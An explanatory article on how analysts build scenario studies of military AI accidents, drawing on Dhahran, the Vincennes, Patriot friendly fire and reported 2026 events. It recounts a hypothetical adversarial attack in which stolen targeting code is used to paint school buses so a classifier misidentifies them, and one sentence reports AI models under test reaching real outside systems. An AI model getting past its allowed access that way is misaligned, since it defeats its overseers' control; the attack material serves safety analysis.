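# Scenario analysis of military AI accidents, and the influence of fictional wargames on AI policy

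## What a scenario study of military AI accidents is

In a scenario study of military AI accidents, an analyst picks a way a military AI system could fail, invents a reasoned sequence of events in which it does, and works through the consequences on paper, in a discussion or in a game. The aim is to find weaknesses in the system, and in the plans of the people around it, before they cause deaths.

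Researchers use scenarios because evidence about real military AI accidents is scarce. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives only civilian examples of accidents that had already occurred: crashes of self-driving cars, social media algorithms that spread harmful content, arrests after false facial recognition matches, and a racially biased hospital algorithm. The public often learns about military failures from journalists, whose reports rarely establish the cause. *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collects press reports of failures at Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons. The monitor, which labels news stories automatically, classed drone crashes as AI malfunctions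 because the drones fly, watch and strike autonomously. But an autonomous drone can also crash because its engine fails or its radio link drops, and outsiders cannot tell the cause from a newspaper article. Secrecy further limits the evidence. A 2026 publication from Fudan University describes a Pentagon announcement of AI deployments on classified networks, where outsiders would have little chance of hearing about a malfunction.

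Armed forces are deploying AI all the same. According to the same Pentagon announcement, over 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the department's official AI platform, within five months of its launch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that software which analyses intelligence, recommends targets and ranks courses of action is already in use, and that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover it. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes armed forces adopting AI to keep up with rivals, which leaves commanders less time for their own judgement. Arnold and Toner conclude that it will be too late to start studying AI accidents once AI is everywhere. Invented accidents are a poor substitute for a good record of real ones, but nobody outside the armed forces has such a record, and perhaps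 nobody inside them does.

### Accidents and failure modes

An accident here is harm that the people deploying a system did not intend, including harm that results when an enemy deceives the system. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented cases, insurgents steal the source code of an American targeting system and paint school buses with patterns that the system identifies as enemy vehicles. Analysts order strikes, and 140 children die. Arnold and Toner treat this as an AI accident, but CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later taxonomy from the same centre, classifies attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. The wider definition suits military work better because armed forces routinely try to deceive enemy sensors, and the force in this case did not intend to strike school buses.

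A failure mode is a specific way a system can stop doing what its makers intended. Arnold and Toner sort failures into three types. In a robustness failure, abnormal or unexpected inputs cause the system to malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it operates. Assurance failures often involve automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, operators who have seen a system work well for months stop watching it closely, or notice something odd and do nothing about it.

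### Five products that are easy to confuse

Analysts use "scenario", "exercise", "game" and "simulation" loosely, and readers who confuse them will misjudge the evidence. One invented accident shows the differences. In Arnold and Toner's "Phantom missile launches", an American missile defence system called Global Eye can fire interceptors on its own when its algorithms detect a launch with high certainty. Unusual atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait produce a glare on the horizon, which the system classifies as a series of launches, and it fires. Chinese early-warning radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike.

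In a *thought experiment*, an analyst asks whether glare could fool such a system and what would follow, then reasons out the answer on paper or in conversation, without a test, players or a computer simulation. A *written scenario* sets the sequence down in detail, as Arnold and Toner did. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". The author makes every decision in the scenario, including those of the Chinese commanders.

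A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion. A facilitator might present the story to officers and diplomats, stop when the interceptors launch, and ask each participant what they would do next. The exercise is meant to produce these answers, but they don't change the organisers' script. In a *wargame*, the players' decisions change what happens. If the team in the Chinese command post holds its fire, for example, the retaliatory strike in the written version never happens. During play, the organisers introduce new information, called *injects*, such as a second radar track or a call on the hotline. They also need *adjudication*, in which people, rules or software determine the results of the players' moves.

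A *computer simulation* runs without human participants. The US Department of Defense defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something, and a simulation as a method for implementing a model over time. For Global Eye, an engineer could model the sensor and the weather, run the model many thousands of times and count the false launches, which would reveal a good deal about the effects of glare but nothing about how Chinese commanders would act.

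These boundaries are a choice, and official usage draws some of them elsewhere. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency, uses the US joint doctrine definition of wargames as representations of conflict or competition "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". It describes the tabletop exercise as typically a kind of structured wargame, and distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move actual forces and equipment. *Next-generation wargames*, by Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, calls wargames "interactive simulations". A study's label tells a reader little, so it is safer to check who made the decisions and whether those decisions altered events.

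Since about 2023, some games have used language models as players. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can produce plans, advice and game moves in words. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) consider it a category error to treat a game with only such players as wargaming, because wargames exist to study human judgement and the data from such a game concern language models. This objection has less force for AI accidents than for nuclear strategy in general, since the study may be about how a model behaves when it advises a commander. Even then, the model's moves are not a forecast of what officers would do.

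| Product | Who or what makes the decisions | Data it yields | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | The analyst, who reasons out each step | An argument that an outcome is possible | Hours or days of one person's time |
| Written scenario | The author, who fixes every decision in advance | A detailed sequence of events and the points at which it could have branched | Days or weeks of writing and expert review |
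| Tabletop exercise | Participants say what they would do; the script determines what happens next | Stated responses, disagreements, gaps in plans | Some hours from each participant, plus preparation |
| Wargame | Players, subject to adjudication | Moves, and the players' reasons for them | From a few people for a few hours to hundreds of people after months of planning; often $200,000–500,000 for a game with Pentagon incentive funding |
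| Computer simulation | Software, under rules that the modeller wrote | Numerical results from many runs | Mostly the building and checking of the model; further runs are cheap |

Only the wargame row uses published figures; the other rows give rough estimates of effort. GAO asked 42 defence organisations what they had spent on wargames in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and the 35 that supplied costs reported a total of at least $279 million. GAO warns that this total is neither comprehensive nor reliable, because nobody requires the organisations to track this spending. The range of $200,000 to $500,000 covers most awards from the Pentagon's Wargaming Incentive Fund, which pays for about half of the requests it receives.

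### Games that teach and games that analyse

Some wargames are meant to educate and train their players, while analytic wargames are meant to answer a research question. Both can use the same map and scenario, but the organiser has to run them differently. A staff college that wants officers to experience automation bias can make Global Eye fail at a chosen moment and steer the discussion towards the lesson. An analyst who wants to know whether officers would catch the failure unaided must not hint at it, because even one hint would spoil the result. A teaching game in which every player spotted the fault is therefore weak evidence that crews would spot it at sea.

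Panda and Reddie further divide analytic games into exploratory games, which examine a novel problem, and games designed to be run many times. Organisers may run an exploratory game only once or twice, so it is useful mainly for learning how and why the players made their decisions, such as which intelligence they discounted or whether working in a team made them more aggressive. Much of this emerges only in the debrief, when participants explain their reasoning after play. Exploratory games are the natural starting point for studying a new kind of AI system, because nobody yet knows which decision will matter.

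A game designed to be repeated starts from a narrower question. Many groups play the same scenario from the same starting conditions, and the organisers randomly assign players to versions that differ in one respect. Half the groups might learn that an autonomous system launched the interceptors, and the other half that a human officer gave the order. The analyst then compares how often each half retaliates. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues justify such games by what they call the "complexity-scarcity gap". The causes of stability between rival states interact in ways that make theoretical modelling difficult, and data on international crises are too sparse to make up for this. Large numbers of games with human players could supply data to build new models of conflict and test existing ones. But such games are rigid, and moves that the designers did not foresee, which are valuable in an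 exploratory game, cause problems in an experiment.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Many scenarios of military AI accidents centre on escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that has long worked for the armed forces, published the monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* in 2008. The monograph distinguishes two unintended forms of escalation.

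Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that provokes the other side more than the actor expected. In late 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. China entered the war, which went on for two more years.

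Training, rules of engagement and firm command reduce accidental escalation. They do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the forces involved did exactly what their commanders wanted. Learning where the adversary's thresholds lie and making one's own clear helps prevent it. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies both terms to weapons that select and engage targets with minimal human input. It describes a hypothetical naval blockade of autonomous vessels programmed to attack any foreign platform that comes too close. If one of them misjudged the distance and fired on a ship outside the line, the escalation would be accidental. It would be inadvertent if the defender switched the vessels to autonomous mode as a warning and the other side mistook this for the start of an attack.

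History gives reason to doubt scenarios that run straight from a malfunction to a war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. Accidents can still do harm, as the bombs on London showed in a war already under way. But a scenario that skips the decision about how to respond to an accident leaves out the part most in need of study.

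### The Cold War origin of the method

Nuclear strategists in the 1950s also lacked cases to study, because there had been no nuclear wars between states. Panda and Reddie call this the "0-n problem". Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND responded by inventing hypothetical wars. *Scenario planning*, published by SRI, a research institute that later helped bring the technique into business, notes that Kahn is widely credited with originating scenario planning. The practice of setting up a game with an imagined crisis was older. OpAnalytics records that the US Naval War College had called such a set-up the "general situation", a phrase that "scenario" was only beginning to replace in the 1960s. RAND claims credit more specifically for using several alternative futures to widen the range of what planners consider. The Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) recounts that Kahn's *On Thermonuclear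 War* appeared in 1960 and that he later founded the Hudson Institute. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, the book's hypothetical wars came with casualty assessments and descriptions of how survivors would live and rebuild.

*The Use of Scenarios* argues that detail forces analysts to face dynamics they could avoid in abstract discussion, and that scenarios can serve as artificial "case histories" where real examples are few. It answers the complaint that such stories may have no connection with reality by arguing that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that critics cannot be sure what the future will contain. Scholars now call this possibilistic reasoning, which means asking what could happen and how bad it would be, without estimating how likely it is.

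The reply is fair, but it doesn't help us choose which possibilities deserve attention. Early nuclear scenarios show why that choice matters. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely event. Planning for that case, she argued, encouraged hair-trigger alert, which made accidental use of the weapons more likely. RAND later worked to widen the range of scenarios. Digby, Millot and Schwabe (1988), in *How Nuclear War Might Start*, wrote a varied set at the request of the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment, so that official games would not keep using the same few wars.

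### The order of a study

In a scenario study of a military AI accident, the analyst first chooses a failure to examine, usually guided by past accidents, including civilian ones. The analyst then writes the accident as a chain of events in which each step gives a reason for the next. People or language models play through the scenario, and the analyst judges what the result establishes, which is less than a record of real accidents would establish. Finally, the analyst reports the accident, making clear that it is fictional. Some fictional accidents and wars have reached policymakers, but whether they changed any decision is a separate question with its own evidence.

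## Choosing a failure to study from past accidents

Past accidents are a good source of failures to study. The analyst picks a case with a published inquiry and describes its mechanism, the causal path from fault to harm, in terms general enough to apply to other machines. The analyst then lists the conditions the mechanism needed and checks whether they also hold for the AI system in question. If they do, the scenario has a precedent, which makes it harder for a sceptical officer to dismiss. If they do not, the analyst tries another case.

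The best documented military cases are old, and none of the historical accidents discussed here involved machine learning. The systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (Texas National Security Review, 2024) that such cases are still the right foundation, because military AI is also software and will have software's old problems as well as new ones.

### The clock at Dhahran

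On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

When a Patriot radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer calculates a "range gate", the area of sky in which the missile should appear next, and filters out everything outside it. The calculation uses the target's velocity and the time of the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remainder. The University of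 Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* puts the loss at about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 comes to about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated the effect on tracking:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
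| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere in the inquiry, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres, still far too much for the Patriot to track the missile.

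The rounding error alone would have done little harm. Skeel (1992) points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both readings are short by the same proportion, the difference between them is wrong by only 0.0001 percent. But programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an uncorrected time from a corrected one, and the error that had built up over 100 hours no longer cancelled out.

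GAO's account of the people involved is as useful to a scenario writer as the arithmetic. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. American commanders declined to attach data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office received their data, which showed a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

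In general terms, the failure at Dhahran was that a small error grew the longer the system ran, until it stopped tracking real threats, and the operators didn't know how long they could safely run it. An autonomous submarine that estimates its position from its own movements for weeks, with no satellite fix, could meet these conditions. So could a language model that keeps a running summary of a battle, if each new summary builds on the distortions of the previous one. A drone that restarts before every sortie probably wouldn't, so Dhahran would be a poor model for it.

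### Shot-down aircraft and a false alarm

The Patriot failed in the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot fired on the battery, but no one was hurt. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other units and operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained their crews to trust the software. The Register (2004) quotes a British finding that the troops in the Tornado case were inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. According to an Army briefing described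 in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

The task force's figures suggest that the rarity of real missiles also contributed to the failure. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 100,000 observations, a million observations would produce ten false missiles, compared with nine real ones. Any AI classifier that searches for rare threats among common harmless objects has the same problem, even if its test scores are high.

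The case of the cruiser USS Vincennes shows a different kind of failure, in which a system gives correct data and people misread it. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the official investigation found it had been climbing inside the corridor, at between 400 and 475 miles per hour. A scenario based on the first week's statements would therefore have gotten the aircraft's speed, course and change in altitude wrong.

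The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but its display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling. The crew had to work this out by comparing readings taken at different times, in the four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Ding also describes a reconstruction in which Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so a crew member who asked about the old number would have received the altitude of a descending plane. The investigators found little fault with Aegis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised to modify the displays, which suggests that he thought they had contributed to the accident.

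In September 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites reported American missile launches that had not taken place. The usual explanation is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false. The case offers both a sensor error caused by natural conditions and a safeguard that worked, a person with the time and confidence to disbelieve the machine. Arnold and Toner cite an article about the incident, along with the Vincennes, as inspiration for their Global Eye scenario, in which the system can fire without waiting for a person to assess the alarm.

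### What investigators have established about recent cases

An analyst would prefer a case involving modern AI, but the published findings on such cases are much thinner. The most prominent candidate is the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials; later reports give more than 150, including at least 123 children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir, to process intelligence and recommend targets.

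In mid-October 2026 the Pentagon still described its investigation as ongoing and had released no report, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The findings are public only through press reports citing people familiar with the inquiry. Officials told Bloomberg that faulty intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their claim that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill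 Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This legal judgement about the Minab strike does not settle what part the software played. An analyst can still build a scenario in which an old record passes through a fast new tool while staff assume the tool has checked the record's age. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the scenario's notes should call Minab an alleged precedent. Developers also disclosed in 2026 that AI models under test had reached real outside computer systems.

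Incident databases are an imperfect guide to past accidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both fatal Patriot shootdowns and lists The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under each, so a count of its "AI incidents" includes systems with no machine learning. Arnold and Toner want the US government to create a repository that also covers near misses, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database, and to offer companies confidentiality or require them to report. Such a repository would still lack whatever the inquiries it draws on left out. In the official Vincennes report, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Ding counted over 70 references to the ship's captain and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The Defense Science Board's full report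 on the Patriot is classified, and even its task force often lacked the data to determine exact causes.

### Three explanations of why accidents happen

Researchers who compare accidents disagree about their underlying causes, and each explanation suggests different material for a scenario. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads before anyone can contain it. An organisation cannot fully meet the demands of both conditions, because tight coupling calls for central control while complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment. Ding illustrates the theory with a 1979 false alert in which training data entered American missile warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. A scenario based on the theory needs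 at least two small faults, each harmless alone, and too little time to untangle them. The F/A-18 shootdown is a possible model, because Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate tracks of nonexistent missiles.

Research on high reliability organisations starts with successes, such as the US Navy's nuclear submarine and aircraft carrier communities, which have run dangerous technology with excellent safety records. Such organisations defer to experienced people, learn from failures, and move authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation demands. A writer who follows this research has to describe the crew in detail, including their training, how long they have been awake, who may overrule the machine, and what happened the last time someone reported a fault. When the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors,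 the bridge watch was acutely fatigued and the crew had too little training on the navigation system.

Ding's own account, software development lifecycle theory, looks for the causes of an accident as far back as the software contract. Military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which the developer fixes the requirements, then designs, builds and tests in sequence. Operators try the product near the end, when major changes cost too much. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but the Vincennes went to sea without one. On this account, a scenario needs to include who noticed the fatal defect, when they noticed it, and why nobody fixed it.

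Ding argues that the two older theories cannot explain Dhahran, because engineers understood the fault and no change in the Army's culture or structure could have prevented the deaths. GAO's chronology makes the second claim hard to accept. A message on 21 February telling crews to restart the system every few hours might well have saved the barracks, and high reliability organisations are supposed to be good at getting usable warnings to the front line. The evidence for the newer theory is also narrow. Ding examines three American accidents and one success, the software that planned flights during the 17-day evacuation of Kabul in 2021. Ding concedes that the three sets of causes often overlap, and a scenario can combine all three, with a defect dating from the contract, a tired crew, and a second fault on the same night.

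### CSET's risk factors

Arnold and Toner list five conditions they expect to make severe AI accidents more likely, based on earlier accidents with AI and other technologies. They do not estimate how much each condition matters, so the list can serve as a checklist but not as a score. The questions in the right-hand column adapt the list to military systems.

| Risk factor | How it leads to accidents | What to ask about a military system |
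|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Organisations deploy faulty systems or cut corners on testing and training | Did a deadline or a rival's programme shorten the tests? |
| System complexity | Errors spread between parts that depend on each other in opaque ways | Which other systems act on this one's output? |
| Operation too fast for people to intervene | Harm occurs before the operators know there is a problem | How many seconds does the operator have, and what can they check in that time? |
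| Untrained or distracted users | Users trust the system too much, or their attention fades over long routine use | What have crews practised, and what have they never seen? |
| Many instances of one system | A single flaw causes failures in many places | How many units run the same model, and how soon would a correction reach them? |

The last row is especially important in AI scenarios. The Patriot's clock error depended on how long each battery had been running, so batteries would have lost their targets at different times. A flaw in a shared image-recognition model, however, can affect every unit that receives the same unusual input, perhaps within the same minute.

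### How engineers search for failures

A search that starts from past accidents finds only failures resembling those that someone has already investigated. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search a design more systematically. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, the ways each could fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole. They usually score the entries for severity, likelihood and ease of detection so that they can deal with the worst first. The method suits equipment whose parts break in known ways. No part broke at Dhahran, and an FMEA would have caught the clock error only if an engineer had thought to list "loses precision over long runs" as a way the clock could fail.

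System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the losses that engineers want to prevent. They diagram who or what controls each part of the system, then examine each control action. Harm can follow if the controller fails to give a command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For a Patriot battery, the command to fire is one such action. It wasn't given at Dhahran when a Scud was approaching, and it was given in the Tornado accident when the target was a friendly aircraft. The engineers then ask what could make the controller act that way, such as a timing error or a failed identification signal. They also look for causes that can arise when every component works as specified.

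Both methods require knowledge that outsiders seldom have. GAO's investigators could read the Patriot's assembly code and interview the people who maintained it, while a think-tank analyst may have only a press release and a budget line. The think-tank approach can trace an accident's effects in places that a component list does not cover, such as an enemy command post or a foreign ministry, but its coverage depends on what the writer has read. Machine learning also makes the engineers' method harder, because nobody can list the failure modes of a neural network as they would those of a valve. Arnold and Toner note that modern AI systems have too many possible behaviours to test exhaustively.

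STPA handles this better because engineers can treat an AI model as one controller among several and examine its outputs without understanding how it works internally. An outside analyst can attempt a rough version from public documents. For a tool that recommends targets to a commander, the analyst would ask what happens if the tool recommends a site that is no longer military, makes an otherwise sound recommendation too late, after civilians have moved in, or fails to withdraw a recommendation when new intelligence arrives. An hour of this might produce a dozen candidate failures. Past accidents can then help the analyst choose among them, since a failure whose mechanism has already caused deaths is easier to justify studying than a purely hypothetical one.

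## Writing the accident as a chain of events

After choosing a failure, the analyst writes down how it leads to harm, usually as a chain of events. At each link the analyst assumes something about a machine, a person or an institution, and a specialist can dispute that assumption without judging the whole story. Each link is also a point where something could have stopped the accident.

Arnold and Toner's missile scenario, "Phantom missile launches", is short enough to analyze in full. It is one of twelve stories they describe in their brief as "fictional, but plausible".

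### "Phantom missile launches", link by link

Arnold and Toner cite the 1983 false alarm, the Vincennes, and an entry in the AI Incident Database as inspiration for the scenario as a whole. They don't say which event supports which link, so the matching in this table is an interpretation. The safeguards are also inferred from the story and do not describe actual American or Chinese procedures.

| Link | What the writer has to assume | Closest historical precedent cited | Safeguard that would break the link |
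|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual glare appears over the Bering Strait | The system keeps running in conditions its makers never tested | The 1983 false alarm, usually blamed on sunlight and clouds | Automatic firing switches off outside tested conditions |
| The classifier reports a series of launches | It is highly certain about an unfamiliar image, and no other sensor overrules it | The 1983 false alarm | A launch counts only if a different kind of sensor also detects it |
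| Interceptors fire without human approval | Commanders have allowed this, and nobody can intervene in time | None: people made the decisions in 1983 and on the Vincennes | An officer must approve each launch |
| Chinese radar detects the interceptors | The radar covers their path, and its crew cannot tell what they are | None | The United States warns China at once over a hotline |
| Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike | They believe an attack is under way and act before confirming it | The Vincennes, whose crew misread an aircraft under time pressure | Commanders wait for a confirmed impact before striking back |

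The links about glare and the classifier have the best support. Arnold and Toner explain that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction when their inputs differ systematically from their training data, a problem called distributional shift. Glare of a kind missing from the training data would be such an input. Global Eye fires only when its algorithms assign high confidence, but that offers little protection, because an image classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

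Automatic firing has less support, although the whole accident depends on it. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 would have been a closer precedent than either historical case in the notes, since those batteries operated largely automatically. But they were protecting troops in a war, while Global Eye is guarding a country that appears to be at peace. Arnold and Toner give speed as the reason for automation, because a few seconds can decide whether an interceptor hits. That explains why Strategic Command would want such a system, but not why it was approved by the testers, the lawyers and the generals who would have to answer for it.

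The Chinese half of the story is the weaker one. The Bering Strait separates Alaska from Russia and lies thousands of kilometres from China, so Russian radar might well see the interceptors first, yet Russia does not appear. The link about radar also combines two steps, since the crew must detect an interceptor and then conclude that it is part of an attack on China. Arnold and Toner don't give the interceptors' course or describe relations between the United States and China.

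Relations between the states matter a great deal here. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes a state as launching nuclear weapons only when its inclination to use them crosses a threshold. The inclination is usually far below the threshold and comes closest during a major war or a severe crisis. Arnold and Toner do not say whether the retaliatory strike is nuclear, but similar reasoning applies to any attack on a nuclear power. A writer could repair the link by adding a naval standoff that has already lasted a week. Readers might find the new version more convincing, but it could not be more probable than the old one, because it would describe narrower circumstances.

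### An accident that an enemy causes

The chain in "Insurgents trick targeting system" starts with the theft of the source code for Elendil, the American targeting program, from a contractor's server. The insurgents use the code to design patterns that Elendil will reliably misclassify. They put "enemy" patterns on school buses parked in a poorly secured lot and "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles, then move their leader while the buses make their morning rounds. The Air Force has intelligence that he is about to change safe houses, and its analysts order strikes on several of the buses.

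Better security at the contractor could stop this chain of events at the start. The source code might not be enough, because the insurgents would probably also need the trained model, or a close copy, to design patterns that worked reliably. Arnold and Toner base the deception on laboratory research and press coverage of it. In the best-known study, researchers put a few small stickers on stop signs, and state-of-the-art vision systems failed to recognize the signs. Deceiving a drone with a painted bus roof is a different problem, because the light and distance change, but it is similar enough to be worth testing.

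Arnold and Toner cite no precedent for the orders to strike. An analyst who looked at ordinary video would probably recognise a school bus, so the writer has to explain why nobody looked, or why looking made no difference. Their explanation is a period of high alert and "the heat of the moment". A stronger draft would include how many seconds the analysts had, what was on their screens, and what happened the last time someone let a target go. Showing the analysts ordinary video alongside Elendil's alerts, and giving them time to watch it, would break this link.

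Calling these deaths an accident is a choice, and a counter-intelligence officer would call the episode an attack. The label affects which safeguards people look for. An accident investigator starts with the classifier and the analysts, while someone investigating an attack starts with the contractor's server and the unguarded buses. The writer should list safeguards against both, because either set could have saved the children.

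### Multiplying the links

A chain of events is complete only if every link occurs. Its probability is therefore the probability of the first event multiplied by the conditional probability of each later event, which means its probability given that all the earlier ones have happened. For the missile scenario:

P(strike by this route) = P(glare) × P(false launches, given glare) × P(interceptors fire, given everything so far) × P(Chinese radar detects them, given everything so far) × P(order to strike, given everything so far)

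Nobody knows these values, and the probabilities in the following examples are invented. If each of the five is 0.5, the chain's probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3 percent. If each is 0.1, it is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If one expert put every link at 0.5 and another put every link at 0.1, their estimates for the whole chain would differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

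Using average probabilities instead of conditional ones can make a chain of events look much safer than it is. Suppose that on one day in ten there is a crisis between the United States and China. In a crisis, there is a 90 percent chance that the Americans have switched on automatic firing and a 50 percent chance that Chinese commanders would answer an apparent attack at once. On ordinary days, these chances are 10 percent and 1 percent. Averaged over all days, automatic firing is on 18 percent of the time and the commanders would strike back at once 5.9 percent of the time. Multiplying these averages gives about 1.1 percent. The true chance that both conditions hold on a given day is 4.6 percent, more than four times as high, because both are more likely during a crisis.

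An enemy can make the events in the chain even more dependent on one another. In the Elendil story, the insurgents choose the morning, the buses and the patterns so that all the events occur together. An analyst who treated these as independent pieces of bad luck would badly underestimate the danger.

Even a correct estimate for one chain is of little use for judging the overall risk of accidents, because the risk recurs every day and different routes can lead to the same harm. If the chance of the missile accident is 1 in 100,000 on any day, the chance that it happens at least once in twenty years of operation is about 7 percent. With ten independent routes, each as likely as this one, the twenty-year chance of at least one accident rises to about 52 percent.

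Arnold and Toner use two stories about a power company to show that a safeguard against one route to an accident can leave others open. In the first, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and the company's software shuts down several plants and causes a blackout. The company adds checks that discard obviously wrong data. More than a year later, during a heat wave, the new version runs the turbines past their physical limits to take advantage of high prices, and the blackouts return.

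Baum and colleagues count 14 interrelated routes to nuclear war, some beginning with a false alarm and others with a deliberate attack. They also compile 60 historical incidents that may have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They point out that the probability of at least one war grows over time even if the yearly rate stays constant. They decline to estimate that probability because doing so would require considerable guesswork and experts disagree about how close the past incidents came to war.

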